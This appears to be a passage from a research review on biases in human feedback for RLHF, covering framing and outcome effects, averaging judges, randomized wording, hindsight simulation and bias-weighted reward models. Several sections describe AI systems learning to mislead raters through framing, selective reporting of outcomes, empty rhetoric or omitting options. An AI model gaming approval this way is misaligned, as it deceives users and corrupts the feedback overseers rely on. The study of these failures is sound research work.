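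It seems fair to call this exploitation when the listener does not know that something was left out and would change her mind again if she heard it. Experimenters could test this by giving people the best arguments for the other side after the conversation. Retesting people two weeks later would not be enough, because they may still not have heard those arguments.

Hiding the aim of a conversation also matters, even if every argument in it is good. People usually discount what a salesperson tells them because they know he wants to make a sale. The participants in Teng and colleagues' study did not know that the chatbot had instructions to change their ratings, so they had less reason to be on guard.

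### Learned and instructed influence

Experiments in which a model is instructed to persuade people show what such systems can do, but not that training on approval would lead them to do it, or to do it in the same way. Wen and colleagues found a difference of this kind when they tried to detect misleading programs from a model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it was little better than guessing on the model that had become misleading through RLHF.

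| Study | How the system came to influence people | Moral verdicts? | Could researchers identify errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues | Learned it, with steering people as its goal | No | Only in the task with the two symbols |
| Wen and colleagues | Learned it from rewards meant to reflect human approval | No | Yes, from an answer key |
| Tamura and colleagues | Researchers asked for counterarguments | Yes | No |
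| Lyu and colleagues | Researchers gave it moral principles to argue from | Yes | No |
| Teng and colleagues | Researchers told it which way to push | Yes | No |

None of these studies trained a system on approval and then checked whether it had begun to use framing, order or selective reports of outcomes to win favorable moral verdicts. An experiment could train a model on people's ratings of its accounts of morally questionable decisions, some of which had turned out badly. Researchers would check whether training made the model more likely to write "saved" where it could have written "died", or to leave out bad results. They would then restore the missing results, make the wording neutral, and see whether approval fell.

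The closest existing evidence on selective reporting of outcomes comes from Wen and colleagues, whose question-answering model picked out fragments of a passage to support wrong answers. A system that reported only its good outcomes would be selecting evidence in much the same way. But the evaluators in that experiment could have caught the model by reading the whole passage, while someone judging a decision may have only the system's own account of what happened.

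## Ways to make human verdicts steadier

Developers can collect human verdicts more carefully or correct them afterward. No single method fixes every error, and one that removes noise may leave bias unchanged.

### Averaging several judges

If n judges make independent random errors with a standard deviation of σ, averaging their verdicts reduces the standard deviation of the error to σ/√n. This is because the sum of their errors has a variance of nσ², and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n². Averaging does not reduce any bias the judges share.

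In the example of Ruth and Omar, the bias was 1 and the noise squared was 3. Suppose a developer draws judges at random from a large group with the same bias and noise, and each judge rates the act once.

| Number of judges | Bias of the average | Noise of the average | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.73 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 1.75 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.17 | 1.03 |

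The ratings have to come from different people. Averaging one rating from each of ten judges gives a mean squared error of 1.3, compared with 3.1 for averaging ten ratings from one judge, because repeated ratings reduce only her occasion noise (the variation in her own judgments from one occasion to the next).

In an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman says that averaging 12 underwriters' assessments of the same risk would eliminate the noise and leave the bias. This is a slight overstatement, since averaging 12 assessments still leaves 29% of the noise. He also says that Google has at least four people assess each job candidate independently, and that this cuts the standard deviation of error by at least half, though four assessors halve it only if their errors are independent.

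Kahneman and his co-authors call independence "a prerequisite for the wisdom of crowds" in a passage quoted in *Noise* (2022), Quillette's review of their book. If each judge's errors have variance σ² and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n judges has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With a correlation of 0.3, the average of 100 judges has 55% of a single judge's noise, measured as standard deviation, compared with 10% if their errors were uncorrelated. Averaging therefore reduces noise much less when raters can see each other's answers.

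A large panel can also make a biased verdict look certain. In the disease problem, a majority of 101 students like those Tversky and Kahneman surveyed would almost certainly choose the sure program under the "saved" wording and the gamble under the "die" wording.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) note in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that combining many people's predictions is often more accurate than relying on one person's. But predictions eventually prove right or wrong, while averaging people's answers to a moral question they disagree on because of different values may produce a view that none of them holds.

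### Randomizing order and wording

Developers can turn some shared biases into noise by randomly giving raters different versions of a question, then remove the noise by averaging the answers. With the two wordings weighted equally, the Flemish politicians' average allowance for a first child was €254 for the poorer couple and €250 for the richer one. The effects of the wordings almost exactly cancel, but the politicians did not necessarily favor equal allowances, since neither group gave that answer. The average is correct only if the two wordings bias answers equally in opposite directions.

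The order of questions also affects ordinary labeling work. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which people labeled tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They found offensive language in 40.0% of the tweets when both questions were on one screen, but in 33.8% under one of the orders the experimenters tried.

Earlier texts can still influence a rater's scores when the order is random. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), each rater scored texts in a different random order, and one noticed giving lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts in a row. Because the orders differed, this effect shows up as disagreement between raters, whereas a single fixed order could have pushed everyone's scores for the same texts in the same direction.

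Presenting items in random order helps comparisons between groups more than it helps absolute scores. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labeled examples of a rhetorical device in research papers, and one of the labels was "annoying". One rater used that label for 5.6% of recent papers' examples in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labeled on a different day. Because the examples came in random order, such a drift should raise the figure for every group of papers about equally.

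Sometimes the original order contains information that raters need. *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019) reports that people rating the emotion in spoken remarks agreed more when they heard the remarks in random order than in context. But a remark that sounds calm on its own can be bitter in light of what came before it, so raters who don't hear the context may agree on the wrong answer.

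Randomization is still necessary when language models replace people. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), four models scored new business ventures on eight criteria. For every model, changing the order of the criteria significantly shifted the scores on at least four of them.

Developers can randomize only what they control. They can randomize which of two outputs appears on the left, but not the wording, because the system writes the outputs. If it always writes "saved", no rater sees "died", and the effect of the wording becomes part of the score. To remove that effect, someone other than the system would have to rewrite each output in both wordings and assign the versions at random. Even then, the system would decide which facts to include.

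### Asking under both wordings

Randomizing the wording cancels its average effect but doesn't show whose verdict depends on it. Asking the same person under both wordings does, though some verdicts will flip because of noise. If noise is equally likely to flip a verdict in either direction, the number of flips against the expected direction is an estimate of how many flips in the expected direction are also noise. In McCaffery and Baron's tax experiment, 19 of 49 people reversed their judgment in the expected direction on one set of screens, and one person reversed it in the opposite direction. Subtracting that one leaves about 18 people, or 37%, whom the wording probably swayed.

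Hidden repeats, in which a rater unknowingly judges the same item twice, measure noise more directly. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, one rater kept the original label on 61 of 80 repeats and the other on 67. A developer who mixed exact repeats with reworded ones could see how many more verdicts flip when the wording changes.

It is less clear what to do with verdicts that flip. Discarding them would remove the hardest cases from the training data, and asking raters to reconsider may not help, since a forced delay did not reduce order effects among philosophers. Recording the two answers as a tie seems more honest, because it trains the reward model on the rater's lack of a stable preference between the two outputs.

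### Hiding the outcome

Hiding a decision's outcome from the judge removes both outcome bias and hindsight bias, because a judge cannot hold an unknown result against the person who made the decision. It does not remove framing or order effects. It also removes evidence, since a bad result can be a sign of carelessness, as in the example of the 1,000 drivers.

One compromise is to collect two verdicts. The judge first rates the decision using only what the decision-maker knew at the time. After learning the result, the judge may revise the rating, but must name what the result revealed about the decision. Learning that a physician had overlooked a test result would be a good reason to revise, but the patient's death alone would not. The second verdict might still be biased, since having people estimate the probability first did little to reduce the effect of the outcome in Kneer and Skoczeń's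 experiments. But the first verdict, made without knowing the result, would remain on record.

### Showing raters simulated results

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, recommend nearly the opposite. They are concerned with raters who approve of an answer because they expect good results from it. A system can win that approval by raising expectations instead of giving better advice. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports an example from a shopping task in which RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but it also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language.

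In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the rater gives feedback only after seeing a likely result.

1. A user talks to the system and makes a decision, such as buying a television.
2. A separate simulation predicts what happens next, without reading what the system told the user.
3. The rater sees the conversation and the simulated result, and then judges the system.

A false claim that the television has 8K resolution may persuade the user to buy it but cannot change the resolution in the simulation. Liang and colleagues also prove that the further ahead the simulation runs, the closer raters' choices come to those they would make with full knowledge of the consequences. If each later step counts for 90% as much as the one before and a single step can be worth between 0 and 1, the largest possible error from ignoring later steps is 9 with no hindsight, 1.1 with 20 steps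 of it and 0.05 with 50. But the proof assumes that, apart from random error, raters respond only to the total value of what they see, so it rules out outcome bias from the start.

Researchers trained small Llama models as shopping assistants that knew the features of three products, which customers had to ask about. Another language model played the customers and raters during training. One assistant learned from immediate ratings, and the other learned from ratings given after a simulated result. Then 200 people each tried one of the two assistants.

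| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' decisions to keep or return the product | 64% | 23% |

People liked both assistants about equally until they found out what they had bought. The simulation did not have to be very good. In another test, a model trained on immediate ratings had an average benefit of −0.71. The average rose to 0.18 when a larger model simulated the results, and to 0.12 when the assistant's own model simulated them.

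Raters can punish only the failures they see in the simulation. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only a $950 model, although a $770 model also had them. The customer would have learned that the racks were adjustable, and so would have had no reason to complain.

### When knowing the result helps

The result helps the rater in the shopping task because it reveals whether the television had 8K resolution, which the assistant already knew from the list of features. When a result reflects only chance, it can mislead the rater. The bypass operation in Baron and Hershey's experiment was a good decision, even though 8% of such operations kill the patient.

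Suppose a system recommends the operation, and raters see a simulated result each time. If they give a success 1 point and a death −5, the average score is 0.92 × 1 − 0.08 × 5 = 0.52, so the system learns to recommend it. If outcome bias makes them give a death −15 instead, the average is −0.28, and the system learns to advise against an operation that most patients should have. More simulations would not correct this, because the raters penalize every death too heavily.

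Showing raters the whole range of results might help. A rater who reads that 92 of 100 simulated patients recovered and 8 died is judging the risk instead of one patient's luck. Kneer and Skoczeń found that reading both possible endings reduced the effect of the outcome on blame, which gives some reason to think this would work. However, Liang and colleagues tested only advice about shopping, restaurants and courses.

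### Separating what people want from how they err

Developers could instead leave the raters' errors in the data and try to correct for them with a model of how people err. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that such a model cannot be inferred from behavior alone.

They imagine an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. To explain this behavior, the observer needs a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions, including any errors. The only requirement is that p(R) matches the behavior. At least three absurd explanations always do:

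- The person wants nothing and would act this way regardless.
- The person wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake.
- The person wants the opposite of what she does and always makes the worst possible choice.

Choosing the simplest explanation, as a scientist normally might, does not rule out the absurd ones, because each takes only a few more words to state once the behavior is known. A realistic explanation is probably longer, since it has to say which biases the person has and how strong each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. They do show that any explanation has an opposite of about the same length, in which both the wants and the planner are reversed.

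In their poker example, Alice holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She would make the same call whether she wanted his money and trusted the odds, or wanted to flatter him by losing and took his confidence as a sign that he had the better cards.

The reward model that learned q + 0.5f from raters' choices has the same problem. Raters who value reassuring wording for its own sake would make the same choices as raters it misleads. To tell them apart, a developer has to assume something about what counts as an error, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. The invariance test depends on the normative assumption that replacing "save five" with "kill one" changes nothing that matters.

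### Intervening instead of watching

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether an AI system could detect a user's bias by changing what happens to the user. In their model, the user repeatedly chooses between slot machines and learns which pays best, while the system sees only the choices.

If the user sees every win correctly but mistakes half of the losses for wins, a machine that pays 60% of the time will seem to pay 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 80% of the time. The user will behave exactly like an unbiased person playing a machine that pays 80% of the time, so an observer can't tell the two apart, however long they watch.

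Confirmation bias is easier to expose, at least in theory. In the model, a user with this bias mistakes losses for wins more often when she already expects to win. If the system makes a user's favorite machine lose repeatedly, an unbiased user will soon leave it, but a biased one will keep playing. In simulations, the two kinds of user made almost completely different choices after 16 rounds when the system forced them to keep playing the machine, and after 27 rounds when it waited for them to choose it.

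This does not work for every bias. A user who overlooks some wins but never misreads a loss will react to forced losses as an unbiased person would. Biechy and colleagues did not test human users. They say that even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice and that systems should never invent results.

Intervening does not avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result either, because their observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, including under interventions. Biechy and colleagues can identify the bias because they assume how an unbiased user learns. Asking for a verdict under both wordings is a much less intrusive intervention, but it also requires an assumption about which differences should not matter.

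### Giving doubtful labels less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have a language model decide which human choices look biased. They add a weight β to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

Developers usually use the same β for every comparison. Horter and colleagues calculate a separate one for each, from the language model's estimate D of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a bias:

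β = logistic(k(θ − D))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which the weight falls to one half, and k determines how sharply it falls. In their main test, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A choice with a D of 0.3 therefore had a weight of 0.95, while one with a D of 0.5 had a weight of 0.05 and almost no effect on the reward model.

The test used about 29,000 questions on 29 cognitive biases, each with a correct answer and a biased one. The researchers simulated the raters' choices, with three favoring the biased answer for every one favoring the correct answer. A model trained with all choices weighted equally answered correctly only 1.8% of the time, down from 42.4% before training. With the new weights, it answered correctly 67.6% of the time, and still 53.5% when biased choices outnumbered correct ones five to one.

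In a smaller test with 205 questions, weighting worked better when the language model examined the choice as well as the question. Weights based only on whether the question might invite bias gave 9.4% correct answers, no better than equal weights. Such weights also discount the raters who resisted the bias, whose labels are the most useful.

The gain depends on how well the language model recognizes each bias. In the main test, it identified the biased answer in 82% of pairs, after the researchers had used 20 labeled examples of each bias to correct its systematic mistakes. Where the language model was barely better than guessing, the weights made almost no difference. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random weights, but not with training on the language model's own choices. That might have worked just as well, since the language model was right more often than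 the simulated raters.

Moral verdicts would be a harder test, because there are no agreed answers to check the language model against. The model may also have its own biases, such as the preference for inaction that Cheung and colleagues found. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism in using a model to decide that people did not mean what they chose. A rater who rejects a harmful but beneficial act may be showing omission bias, or she may believe that people should not do harm even for a good end. Giving her verdict less weight would settle that dispute in favor of whatever moral view the language model had learned.
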